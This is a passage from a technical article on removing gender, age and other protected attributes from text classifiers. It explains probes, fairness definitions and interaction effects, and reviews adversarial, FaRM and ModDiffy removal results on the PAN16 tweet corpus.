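# Removing gender, age and other protected attributes from classifiers: one at a time or together

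## What it means to remove an attribute, and for effects to add up

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as loan applications into approve or decline, tweets into hateful or harmless, and biographies into nurse or surgeon. Most classifiers learn from examples, and they often pick up characteristics of people that, by law or common agreement, should not affect the decision. Researchers call these characteristics protected attributes, and the usual ones are gender, age and race. Computer scientists have developed many methods for removing a protected attribute from a classifier, so that it no longer uses the attribute or no longer holds any trace of it.

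Much of this work treats one attribute at a time. But people have a gender, an age and a race, and a developer who wants to remove all three from a classifier must choose between removing them one by one and removing them together. The two approaches can give different results. Removing gender may also remove some information about age, or it may help women on average while leaving older women worse off. We need a few definitions and a little arithmetic to say exactly when such effects have occurred.

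### How a classifier comes to hold an attribute nobody gave it

A text classifier first splits the text into words or pieces of words and looks up a list of numbers for each. A part of the network called the encoder then processes these lists in order and condenses them into one list of fixed length, called the representation. A smaller part of the network turns the representation into a decision. If the text is x, its representation is h(x) and the decision is c(h(x)).

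Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, built a classifier of this kind that represents each tweet as 300 numbers. They deleted mentions of other users from the tweets and trained the classifier to guess which tweets had contained one. It never received the tweet author's gender or age. They then trained a probe, a new classifier that receives only the representation, to guess those attributes. On tweets from the PAN16 collection, the probe got gender right 60.1% of the time and age (under 35, or 35 and over) 59.4%. The groups were equal in size, so random guessing would score 50%. Leakage is the probe's accuracy above chance, which was 10.1 percentage points for gender and 9.4 for age.

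The encoder kept gender even though Elazar and Goldberg had balanced the data so that an author's gender did not help predict the right answer. Ordinary training leads an encoder to keep whatever helps with the task, but does not penalize it for keeping other information. Presumably some of the words that mark a tweet as conversation are also used at different rates by women and men, or by younger and older people.

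Leaving the attribute out of the input therefore achieves little. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, attribute this to "redundant encodings", meaning that other features already predict the attribute. In text, much of this information comes from writing style. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, list hedges ("I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives like "lovely" as features that women use more often on average. They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real workplace requests in two styles, one associated with women and one with men. Language models gave plainer and less formal replies to the requests written in the style associated with women. Signing the request with a woman's or a man's name had no comparable effect, so deleting names removes only the weaker cue.

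How much the wording alone reveals about the writer depends on the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that had predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a language model's internal states with accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98. A simple classifier that counted words and short strings of letters reached the same range without a language model. The users in those conversations were role-played, which may explain why the cues were so much stronger than in the tweets. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model worked out who was writing or that the decision depends on it.

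### Three aims that go by the name of removal

"Removing gender" can mean preventing a probe from predicting it, equalising decisions between women and men, or keeping a decision the same if the person's gender were different. Papers switch between these aims, and achieving one does not guarantee the others.

An attribute is fully hidden only if no probe can recover it, but experiments can test only particular probes. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, an adversary was trained to predict race from an encoder's output while the encoder was trained to prevent it. The adversary's final score of 49.0% suggested that race was completely hidden, but a new probe of the same design scored 56.0% on the same data. A low score can mean that the representation is clean or that the test is weak. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that the score of a linear probe, which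 can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, depends on the representation's shape, the sample size and how many texts carry any demographic evidence.

Equalising decisions concerns the classifier's output. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a loan, and 40 of the women and 60 of the men would repay it. A classifier approves 36 women, 32 of whom would repay, and 54 men, 48 of whom would repay.

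- The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier approves: 36% of women and 54% of men.
- The true positive rate is the share it approves among those who merit approval: 32 of 40 women and 48 of 60 men, 80% in both cases.
- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and this classifier misses it by 18 points.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and this classifier meets it with a gap of 0.

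Differences of this sort are decision gaps, and researchers disagree about which one matters. A perfect classifier here would approve 40 women and 60 men, and Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equal opportunity, object that demographic parity would forbid it. Parity would also let a bank choose men carefully and women carelessly, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, reply in effect that discrimination may have contributed to the difference between 40 and 60. If it has lowered one group's measured merit, a rule that takes merit as given perpetuates the discrimination.

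The remaining aim is fairness to each individual. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who should get the same answer had their race or gender differed, with all other attributes constant. That last condition is difficult because gender may have shaped the applicant's career and income, and somebody has to decide which of these would change too. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that applying the definition requires a causal diagram of how the variables influence one another.

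This is even harder with text. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) tests classifiers by changing the identity that a text mentions and checking that the prediction barely changes. That is a good test of how a classifier treats texts *about* a group, but swapping a word usually can't change the author's own gender. Van Koevering and Field's rewriting comes closer to doing that, and human judges agreed that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites still asked for the same thing, but it alters only a handful of known features of style.

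Perfectly hiding an attribute on a dataset guarantees demographic parity on that dataset, because the classifier computes its decision from the representation and so cannot use information the representation lacks. Elazar and Goldberg also derive equal opportunity for data balanced like theirs, but that step of the proof fails. Suppose half of the women and half of the men merit selection. A classifier selects 90% of the deserving women and 10% of the undeserving women, but 70% of the deserving men and 30% of the undeserving men. It selects 50% of each gender, so no probe could predict gender better than chance from a representation that contained only this decision. The classifier still violates equal opportunity, because its true positive rate is 90% for women and 70% for men.

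Even the link between removing an attribute and demographic parity holds only for a given population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee parity for every classifier built on it and every population, and points out that the pool of applicants changes between universities and between years. Parity is also possible without removing the attribute. A bank can leave gender in the data and set a different cut-off score for each group so that approval rates match.

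Changing a probe's predictions may also do nothing for the people concerned. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied speech recognisers, which make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. In one run, they shifted the internal states for male speakers towards those for female speakers, who had fewer errors. The share of male clips that a probe classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the word error rate for those speakers rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. The best of their 22 follow-up runs changed the probe's classification of fewer than half of the clips. These runs shifted an attribute instead of erasing it, but erasing one may likewise change a probe's predictions without improving outcomes.

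Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that an algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) argues that the two are different.

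### Separate, stacked and joint removal

With two attributes, removal can be separate, stacked or joint. Separate removal takes out only one attribute, such as gender, and leaves age alone. Stacked removal learns a procedure for each attribute independently, then applies both. Joint removal uses a single procedure that takes both attributes into account. Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* by projecting several attributes out of a representation at once.

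A toy example shows why stacking and joint removal can give different results. Suppose each text is represented by just two numbers, making it a point on a plane. Women's texts are at (1, 0) and men's at (−1, 0), so gender lies along the horizontal axis. Age lies along a slanted direction, (0.6, 0.8), because some words that separate women from men also separate old from young. Removing an attribute means subtracting the part of each point that lies along that attribute's direction.

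| Removal | Where a woman's text ends up | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Gender only | (0, 0) | 0.0 |
| Age only | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.8 |
| Stacked, adding the two corrections | (−0.36, −0.48) | 0.6 |
| Joint | (0, 0) | 0.0 |

Men's texts end up as far from zero as women's texts, but on the opposite side, so any distance above zero lets a probe tell women from men. Removing age alone shrinks the gender trace from 1.0 to 0.8, a helpful spillover (a change along one attribute caused by treating another). Stacking the two corrections leaves a larger gender trace than removing gender alone. Each correction subtracts the part that the gender and age directions share, so stacking subtracts it twice and pushes the women's texts past zero to the other side.

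The order of removal also matters. Removing gender first, then age from the output, leaves no trace of gender, but removing age first leaves a gender trace of 0.48. This happens because the age step tilts the gender difference into a direction that the gender step was not trained to remove. Joint removal avoids this by removing both directions together. In a two-dimensional representation that removes everything, but a real representation has hundreds of dimensions left.

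### When two removals interact

Whether two removals add up is a question about four versions of the same classifier: one with neither removal, one with each removal alone, and one with both. For any measured outcome m, such as leakage, accuracy or a decision gap, the interaction is

I = m(both) − m(gender only) − m(age only) + m(none).

Removing gender alone changes the outcome by m(gender only) − m(none), and removing age alone changes it by m(age only) − m(none). If the effects add up, removing both should give m(gender only) + m(age only) − m(none). I is the actual outcome of removing both minus this prediction. It is zero if the effects add up, positive if the outcome is higher than predicted, and negative if it is lower. "Both" can mean stacked or joint removal, and the two may give different values of I.

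Whether a positive I is good depends on m. If m is accuracy, a positive I is good, because the two removals together reduce accuracy less than their separate effects would suggest. If m is leakage, a positive I means that more of the attribute survived than expected. In the toy example, with m as the distance in the last column, stacking gives 0.6 − 0 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.8. Joint removal, which worked perfectly, still gives 0 − 0 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.2. Adding the separate effects predicts a distance of −0.2, but a distance can't fall below zero, so some of the apparent interaction comes only from that limit.

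Medical researchers use the same formula when they give patients treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, stress that whether effects interact depends on the scale. Suppose a classifier has a decision gap of 20 points, which gender removal alone cuts to 14 and age removal alone to 10. On the additive scale, the two together should leave 4 points. On the multiplicative scale they should leave 7, because gender removal leaves 70% of the gap and age removal leaves 50%, and 70% of 50% is 35%. If the measured gap is 7 points, there is an interaction of +3 on the additive scale and none on the multiplicative scale. A paper that reports "non-additive" effects should state the scale and include a statistical test, because a few points can come from chance.

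### When people belong to two groups

The word "non-additive" also turns up in a question about people. Women form a marginal group, a group defined by one attribute, and so do older people. Older women form a combined group, which much of the literature calls intersectional. Does the classifier treat older women as its treatment of women and its treatment of older people would lead one to predict? With r for the selection rate, the additive version of the question is

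D = r(old women) − r(old men) − r(young women) + r(young men).

Epidemiologists call this quantity the interaction contrast when they ask whether two risk factors together produce more disease than the sum of their separate effects, as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*. The arithmetic is the same as for I, but I compares four versions of a classifier on the same people, while D compares four groups of people under one classifier.

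An extreme case shows what D detects. Four hundred people apply, 100 in each combined group, and the classifier selects all the young women and old men, and nobody else.

| | Women | Men | Selection rate by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Old | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Selection rate by gender | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares rates by gender finds a rate of 50% for both groups, and an auditor who compares them by age finds the same. Those figures would lead them to predict a rate of 50% for every combined group, which is off by 50 points in all four cells. D is 0 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −200 points, the lowest possible value. Given only the decision, a probe for gender and a probe for age each score 50%, which is chance, but a probe for the combined group would score 50% where chance is 25%.

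I can be zero even when D is large. If removing gender, age or both changes no decision in the table, the effects add up exactly and I is zero for every selection rate, even though old women are still never selected.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, constructed this example with race in place of age. They named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. A classifier with this problem looks fair for every marginal group but is badly unfair to some combined group. They add that requiring equal opportunity doesn't prevent this, since the classifier also meets that requirement if merit is spread evenly over the four cells. The problem can arise without anyone intending it, and Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness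 of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the same pattern for several common fairness methods, which often satisfy the constraints for marginal groups but violate them for combined ones.

The natural remedy is to check the combined groups as well, but their number grows fast. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, distinguish checks on marginal groups, on full combinations, and on both together. Subramanian and colleagues also count partial combinations, such as older women of any race. Two attributes with two values each then give 8 groups to check, and four such attributes give 80. Many of those groups are small, and Ferrara warns that estimates for small groups are so noisy that audits raise false alarms. Kearns and colleagues handle this by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. If the overall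 selection rate is 50%, selecting no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population counts for 0.005, the same as selecting half of the population at a rate of 49%. Foulds and colleagues object that this gives too little weight to the minorities most in need of protection. They instead compare outcome rates between all combined groups regardless of size, so noisy estimates for small groups are again a problem.

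This concern predates the machine learning work. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that US discrimination law treated race and sex separately and so overlooked Black women. She discusses several of their lawsuits and compares their position to standing at a crossroads, where traffic from either street, or both, can hit them. Black women, she wrote, sometimes meet the discrimination that white women meet, sometimes the kind that Black men meet, often both combined, and sometimes a kind that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". Only this last kind necessarily makes D nonzero. A classifier that marks women down by 10 points and older people by 10, and therefore older women by 20, has a D of exactly zero but still treats older women worst.

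## Scrubbing age, gender or both from tweets

In 2021 a group of researchers published the four versions of a tweet classifier needed to test for an interaction: untreated, stripped of age, stripped of gender, and stripped of both. Joint removal hid age and gender better than the separate effects would predict, but the evidence is weaker than it first looks. Two of the researchers later found that a good deal of information about combined groups remained.

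### A corpus built from LinkedIn profiles

The tweets come from PAN, a yearly competition in digital forensics and the analysis of writing style. In 2016, teams had to predict writers' age and gender from their text. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organisers built the training data. Annotators looked for public LinkedIn profiles that listed a Twitter account, and kept accounts run by one identifiable person. They took the person's age from a published birth date or, more often, estimated it from the year the person started a degree. Someone who started in 1990, for example, was labelled as aged 35 to 49. They inferred gender from the photograph and name, and left out anyone they were unsure about. Two annotators worked independently and a third settled disagreements.

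The English part has 428 authors by the organisers' count, half women and half men, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Only 26 of them are aged 18 to 24, and only 6 are 65 or over. Someone who started a degree at 40 would be labelled much younger than they are. Because of Twitter's privacy policy, the dataset's page, *PAN16 Author Profiling*, provides only links to the tweets, so each team has to download the text itself.

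Elazar and Goldberg used this corpus to test attribute removal. They were interested in decisions like hiring and credit but knew of no suitable public dataset. They instead chose the task described earlier, predicting which tweets had mentioned another user, because it was harmless and they could get the answers from the tweets themselves. They merged the organisers' age groups into two and drew 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing, balanced by task answer and by the attribute under study. A network that they trained directly on the attributes got gender right for 67.7% of tweets and age for 64.8%. Probes of the untreated mention classifier scored 60.1% and 59.4%, more than half of that network's gain over the 50% expected from guessing.

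There are so few authors that the 160,000 tweets include several hundred from each. A probe can score higher by learning individual people's habits, unless its test tweets come from people who are not in its training data.

### Training an encoder against a discriminator

Adversarial removal adds a third part to the encoder and the task classifier. This part, called a discriminator or adversary, predicts the protected attribute from the representation. Training repeats three steps:

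1. The encoder turns a batch of tweets into representations.
2. The discriminator predicts each author's gender from them, and the training program adjusts the discriminator to reduce its errors.
3. The program adjusts the encoder and the task classifier to reduce errors on the task and increase the discriminator's errors.

Step 3 lowers L(task) − λ L(discriminator). Each L is a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse, and λ sets the weight on hiding gender. Elazar and Goldberg carry out steps 2 and 3 in a single pass. A layer between the encoder and the discriminator leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward but multiplies the correction signal by −λ on the way back. The same signal therefore improves the discriminator and makes the representation less useful to it.

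As with race, the discriminators for gender and age ended at about 50% accuracy, but fresh probes still scored 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age. Adversarial training removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 points of gender leakage and 2.1 of the 9.4 points of age leakage, and it lowered task accuracy by about two points. Leakage probably remained because the encoder only has to defeat the current discriminator while both keep changing, whereas a fresh probe can train for as long as needed on a fixed representation.

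Stronger discriminators had mixed results. Using five at once cut gender leakage to 4.1 points and age leakage to 5.7, but with ten the network could not learn the task. A single, much larger discriminator cut gender leakage to 5.4 points but left age leakage at 9.8, slightly above where it had started.

In the same year, Li, Baldwin and Cohn extended the method to several attributes in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations* (2018), giving each attribute its own discriminator. Training minimizes L(task) − λ₁L₁ − λ₂L₂ − …, which trains a single encoder against all the discriminators at once. They tested this on Trustpilot reviews, with a classifier that predicts the rating and discriminators that predict the reviewer's age, gender and country.

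The country discriminator was right for 53.4% of reviews before removal. Removing country alone lowered this to 22.1%, close to the 20% expected by chance, but removing all three attributes lowered it only to 28.1%. Joint removal did about as well as separate removal for age (61.8% against 61.1%) and gender (62.5% against 62.9%). Removing another attribute also lowered the country score considerably, to 41.0% for age alone and 42.7% for gender alone. Adding the three separate effects predicts a country score of −1%, so joint removal could not have matched the sum. All these scores come from the discriminators themselves, and Elazar and Goldberg's result gives good reason to distrust such scores.

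### Four versions of one classifier

In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) compared all four versions on PAN16 and measured each with fresh probes. They encoded the tweets with BERT, a pretrained language model, then passed the result through a "scrubber", a small two-layer network whose output went to both the task classifier and the discriminators.

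They also changed the goal of training. If an attribute has only two groups, penalising correct predictions is a poor way to hide it. The network learns representations from which the discriminator predicts the opposite group, and a new probe only has to flip the answer. Their method, Adversarial Scrubber, rewards uncertainty instead. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H. A discriminator that gives a 50% chance that the author is a woman has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that gives 90% has 0.47 bits. For several attributes, the encoder, scrubber and task classifier together minimise

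L(task) − λ₁ Σ H(dₙ(u)) + λ₂ Σ δ(dₙ(u)),

where u is the scrubber's output, dₙ is the discriminator for attribute n, and the sums run over the attributes. The δ term is the penalty for correct predictions, and they switch it off (λ₂ = 0) for attributes with two groups. The updates alternate as before, with the discriminators first and everything else second.

The two-attribute experiment used 120,000 training tweets and 30,000 test tweets, all labeled for both attributes. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's members that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that group. For the probes, a score of 50 is chance level. The fourth row gives the additive prediction.

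| Removal | Age probe | Gender probe | Mention task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 69.3 | 88.6 |
| Age only | 61.5 | 62.6 | 88.7 |
| Gender only | 60.6 | 64.2 | 88.6 |
| Both, if the effects added up | 55.6 | 57.5 | 88.7 |
| Both, as measured | 53.8 | 54.4 | 88.6 |

If the effects of the two removals added, the score after joint removal would be 61.5 + 60.6 − 66.5 = 55.6 for age and 62.6 + 64.2 − 69.3 = 57.5 for gender. The measured scores are lower, so the interaction I is −1.8 for age and −3.1 for gender. Joint removal therefore lowered the scores by more than the sum of the separate effects. The shortfall is larger on the multiplicative scale, which predicts scores 7.4 points above chance for age and 9.3 for gender, while the measured scores are 3.8 and 4.4 points above chance.

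However, the interaction changes sign on the other measure of leakage that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report, minimum description length. This is the length of the message needed to tell someone every author's age, say, when they already have the representations. A longer message means less leakage. For age, the length is 196.4 with no removal, 224.2 after scrubbing age, 222.6 after scrubbing gender and 231.5 after scrubbing both. Adding the two separate effects to the starting length predicts 250.4, so scrubbing both raised the length by less than the sum of the separate effects. The same is true for gender, where the predicted length is 243.5 and the measured length is 230.9. The cause is probably a ceiling on the length, since a later method that left nothing for the probe to detect on these tweets reached only about 234.

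Scrubbing either attribute lowered the other attribute's probe score more than its own. Scrubbing age lowered the age score by 5.0 points and the gender score by 6.7. Scrubbing gender lowered the gender score by 5.1 points and the age score by 5.9. If the method worked by finding and deleting the cues to one attribute, that attribute's score should have dropped the most. Both runs seem instead to have removed much the same general information about the tweets' authors.

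The discriminators may not have caused all of that loss. The untreated scores come from BERT's output, while all the others come from the scrubber's output, two layers further on. Even without discriminators, layers trained only on the task may drop some information about the author. A scrubber trained that way would show how much, but the comparison doesn't include one. If the extra layers did remove information, the untreated scores are too high for a fair comparison, and the true interaction on the F1 scale is stronger than −1.8 and −3.1.

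A more serious doubt, which points the other way, is that the interaction may only reflect two poor runs. In their single-attribute experiments, on a slightly larger sample of the same corpus, scrubbing gender lowered the gender score from 68.6 to 48.6 and scrubbing age lowered the age score from 59.0 to 50.5, both close to chance. In the two-attribute experiment, scrubbing each attribute separately with the same method left gender at 64.2 and age at 61.5. If separate scrubbing had worked as well as it did in the single-attribute experiments, joint removal would have had no room to improve on it.

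The untreated age score also differs by 7.5 points between the two samples, more than twice the larger interaction. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested which version hid the attributes best but reported no test of the interaction, and without one I would not be convinced by an interaction of two or three points.

### What survives for combined groups

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, also tested the jointly scrubbed classifier with a probe that predicts the combined group, such as young women. They measure leakage as the number of points a probe scores above always guessing the largest group, which scores a little above 50 for age and for gender. By this measure, the classifier leaked 2.2 points for age and 1.6 for gender, but 9.1 for the combined groups.

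This is possible because each discriminator predicted only one attribute, so training did not directly penalize traces of the combination. Suppose the four combined groups are equally large and the representation keeps a single yes-or-no feature. The feature is present in 68% of tweets by young women and older men, and in 32% of tweets by older women and young men. Like the decisions in the fairness gerrymandering example, it is useless for predicting either age or gender on its own. But a probe can guess "young woman" when the feature is present and "older woman" when it is absent, and be right 34% of the time, 9 points above the 25% expected by chance.

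Not all of the 9.1 points need this explanation. If a probe gets age right 53.8% of the time and gender right 54.4% of the time, independently, it gets both right 29.3% of the time, 4.3 points above chance. The same sum for the untreated classifier gives 21.1 points, and the measured figure was 20.7. Before scrubbing, then, the combined groups leaked about as much as one would expect from age and gender separately. Afterwards they leaked about twice as much as one would expect. (This treats F1 scores as accuracies, so it is only a rough check.)

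Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi propose a method of their own, FaRM (Fairness-aware Rate Maximization), which has no discriminator. It borrows a formula from data compression for the number of bits per tweet needed to store a set of representations Z to a precision ε:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ),

where n is the number of tweets, d is how many numbers represent each one, and I here is the identity matrix. The more varied the representations, the more bits they need. Let R(Z | gender) be the average number of bits when women's and men's tweets are stored separately. It is never larger than R(Z), and it equals R(Z) when the two groups are spread out around the origin in the same way. Training maximises

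−L(task) + λ [R(Z | gender) − R(Z)],

which pushes the two groups towards the same spread. The term in brackets can't detect every difference, though. If women's tweets were at (1, 0) and men's at (−1, 0), as in the earlier toy example, it would be zero even though a probe could separate them perfectly.

FaRM has two variants for handling several attributes. N-partition sums one such bracket per attribute. 1-partition uses a single bracket, in which each tweet counts half towards its age group and half towards its gender group. Neither variant uses the combined groups in training. The table gives leakage and gaps in points, and its last column gives the F1 score on the mention task.

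| Version | Age leakage | Gender leakage | Combined-group leakage | Age gap in true positive rate | Gender gap in true positive rate | Mention task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 14.9 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 88.6 |
| Adversarial Scrubber, both | 2.2 | 1.6 | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 88.6 |
| FaRM, N-partition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 87.0 |
| FaRM, 1-partition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 86.4 |

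Both variants almost eliminated the leakage for combined groups and lowered the task score by about two points. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi conclude that robustly removing each attribute helps to protect the combinations. It did here, but the yes-or-no feature above shows that it does not always.

### Less leakage, but not always fairer decisions

The gaps in the table are averages over the two possible answers, mention and no mention. N-partition left no measurable leakage for age or gender, but the gender gap in true positive rate rose from 1.4 to 2.5 points while the age gap fell from 0.9 to 0.3. Both gaps fell with 1-partition.

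It is tempting to read this as a trade-off between attributes that a better design avoids. But on paper the two designs are almost identical. Counting each tweet half towards a group halves that group's weight in the average and leaves its spread unchanged. It follows that

R(Z | both) = ½ R(Z | age) + ½ R(Z | gender),

and the 1-partition penalty is exactly half the N-partition penalty. The variants differ only by a factor of two in λ. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi themselves found that performance hardly changes for any λ between 0.0001 and 1. The difference between gender gaps of 2.5 and 0.9 points is therefore probably chance variation between training runs.

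The test data also add some noise. If the 30,000 test tweets divide evenly, there are 7,500 for each combination of gender and correct answer, and the gap between two rates near 88% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The real uncertainty is larger because many tweets share an author.

The same paper's results on race are better evidence that leakage can fall without decisions becoming more equal. The task is to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad, and the labels for race come from dialect. Adversarial Scrubber cut the probe's F1 score for race from 81.7 to 58.2, but the gap in true positive rate between the two groups rose from 14 to 21 points, a change that is harder to attribute to noise. However, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found on the same kind of task that decision gaps narrowed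 when their method, Obliviator, erased race more thoroughly.

A classifier with no leakage can still have a decision gap, partly because "no leakage" only means that the probe did no better than always guessing the larger group. After N-partition, the classifier's rate of predicting a mention still differed by about 3 points between women and men. Comparing the two papers' figures suggests that the larger gender group wrote 52.8% of the tweets. If so, a 3-point difference in decisions is too small to change the best guess about any author's gender, and a probe given only the decisions would show no leakage.

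Another reason is the cancelling that defeated Elazar and Goldberg's proof. These probes pool all the tweets, so differences among tweets with a mention can offset opposite differences among tweets without one. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when the attribute and the task are correlated, defeating a linear probe both overall and among examples with the same correct answer also removes the linear signal for the task. They then applied a standard removal method to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and some leakage among examples with the same answer remained in every model. PAN16's balanced data avoid that conflict, but the cancelling can still occur. Separate probes for tweets with and without a mention would detect it.

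### How far the results carry

PAN16 is an easy case because of that balance. When Elazar and Goldberg skewed the data so that most tweets with one answer came from women and most with the other came from men, gender leakage in the untreated classifier rose from 10.1 to 14.0 points. Real hiring records may well be skewed this way, and removal then lowers accuracy more. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi used the happy-or-sad tweets to test a version of FaRM that removes race without regard to the task. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points when the races were balanced, and by 8.4 points when 80% of the happy tweets came from one race and 80% of the sad tweets came from the other.

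The mention task also leaves little room for improvement, since the gaps without treatment were only 0.9 and 1.4 points. And wrongly guessing that a tweet mentioned someone does less harm than wrongly rejecting a job or loan applicant.

Later papers made the test a little more realistic by including all five age groups. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) and *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (2022) both use 200,000 PAN16 tweets, and the 2022 paper trains a removable module for each attribute. But people over 65 wrote only 1% of the tweets in the 2023 version, and the original corpus has only six such authors, so any result for women over 65 would depend on a handful of people. *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters* (2024) averages its probes' accuracy over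 the age groups so that large groups don't dominate the score.

The most recent work on attribute removal to use PAN16 appears to be *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization* (2024). It reports that a version of BERT that other researchers had debiased for gender leaked more information about gender than ordinary BERT after training on PAN16. Cost may be one reason for the lack of newer studies, since changes in Twitter's prices for data access made several of the older PAN datasets expensive to rebuild, according to *Beyond Memorization* (2023).

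Newer results on other data cast doubt on FaRM's scores of zero. Akbari and colleagues used the same mention task on tweets with race labels, tried several kinds of nonlinear probe and kept the highest score. After even the best of the earlier methods, which included Adversarial Scrubber and FaRM, race could still be predicted at 12 points above chance. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi had measured 0.3 points for FaRM on that task. Obliviator got close to chance. Simai and Ravfogel (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also report a better trade-off between removal and usefulness than competing methods, without using task labels.

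All of these scores are for single tweets, but a company that stores representations usually has many from the same person. A probe that is right about gender for 54.4% of tweets would be right for roughly 81% of people if it took a majority vote over 100 tweets from each person and its errors were independent. The gain would be smaller in practice because one person's tweets resemble each other. Still, *Beyond Memorization* reports that GPT-4 identified the author's gender in 90.2% of cases on the 2018 PAN data, where it could read 100 tweets by each person.

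## Adding separately trained removal modules together

Adversarial Scrubber and FaRM both change a classifier permanently, so a developer needs a separate version for each combination of attributes to remove. Three attributes require 8 versions, including the untreated one, and ten require 1,024. Sometimes the developer also wants to restore a removed attribute. In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, Kumar, Lesota and colleagues give the example of a search engine, which should ignore gender when somebody asks how to become a CEO but may need it for a question about early signs of pregnancy.

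A tidier arrangement would use one small add-on, or module, per attribute. The developer trains each module once and switches on the ones each input needs, so three modules cover all 8 versions. This approach, called stacked removal, depends on separately trained modules still working when combined. On the PAN16 tweets, two stacked modules hid each attribute about as well as that attribute's own module did alone. Each module had also helped hide the other attribute when used alone, but this extra benefit disappeared when the two were stacked.

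### How ModDiffy builds a module

ModDiffy is the method that Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues propose in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*. It starts from BERT-Base, a version of BERT with about 110 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. A module is a list of changes to those weights, nearly all of them zero. If θ stands for the classifier's weights and δ for a module's changes, the classifier with gender removed has the weights θ + δ(gender). The post-hoc variant of ModDiffy goes as follows:

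1. Train BERT and a task head, the small part that turns a representation into a decision, to predict mentions. Then freeze both.
2. For one attribute, run tweets through the network with weights θ + δ and adjust only δ.
3. Keep the largest changes, at most 1% of all weights, and train those a little longer.
4. Do the same for the next attribute, starting again from the untreated θ.
5. When using the classifier, add any selection of modules. The weights θ + δ(gender) + δ(age) are meant to remove both attributes.

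Training in step 2 lowers the sum of three losses. The task loss keeps the mention predictions accurate. The debiasing loss comes from five discriminators with a reversed training signal, as in the adversarial methods described earlier. The sparsity loss counts the nonzero changes. Because a count does not vary smoothly and training needs a quantity that does, ModDiffy represents each change as a size multiplied by a random mask and penalises the sum of the masks' probabilities of being nonzero.

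All the versions use the same task head, so each module must leave the representation in a form that this head can still use. Hauzenberger and colleagues rely on this to make the modules compatible. However, training only imposes this requirement on each module separately and never tests the modules added together.

A parallel variant trains the core network and the modules in alternation, batch by batch. Its gender module for PAN16 changed only 0.01% of the weights (around 11,000), while its age module used the full 1%. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) describes a similar contrast in product recommendation systems, where a few components of the representation are usually enough to predict gender, while age and occupation are spread over many more. Applying the same amount of removal to both attributes therefore removes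 too much for gender or too little for age.

### Why adding weights need not add effects

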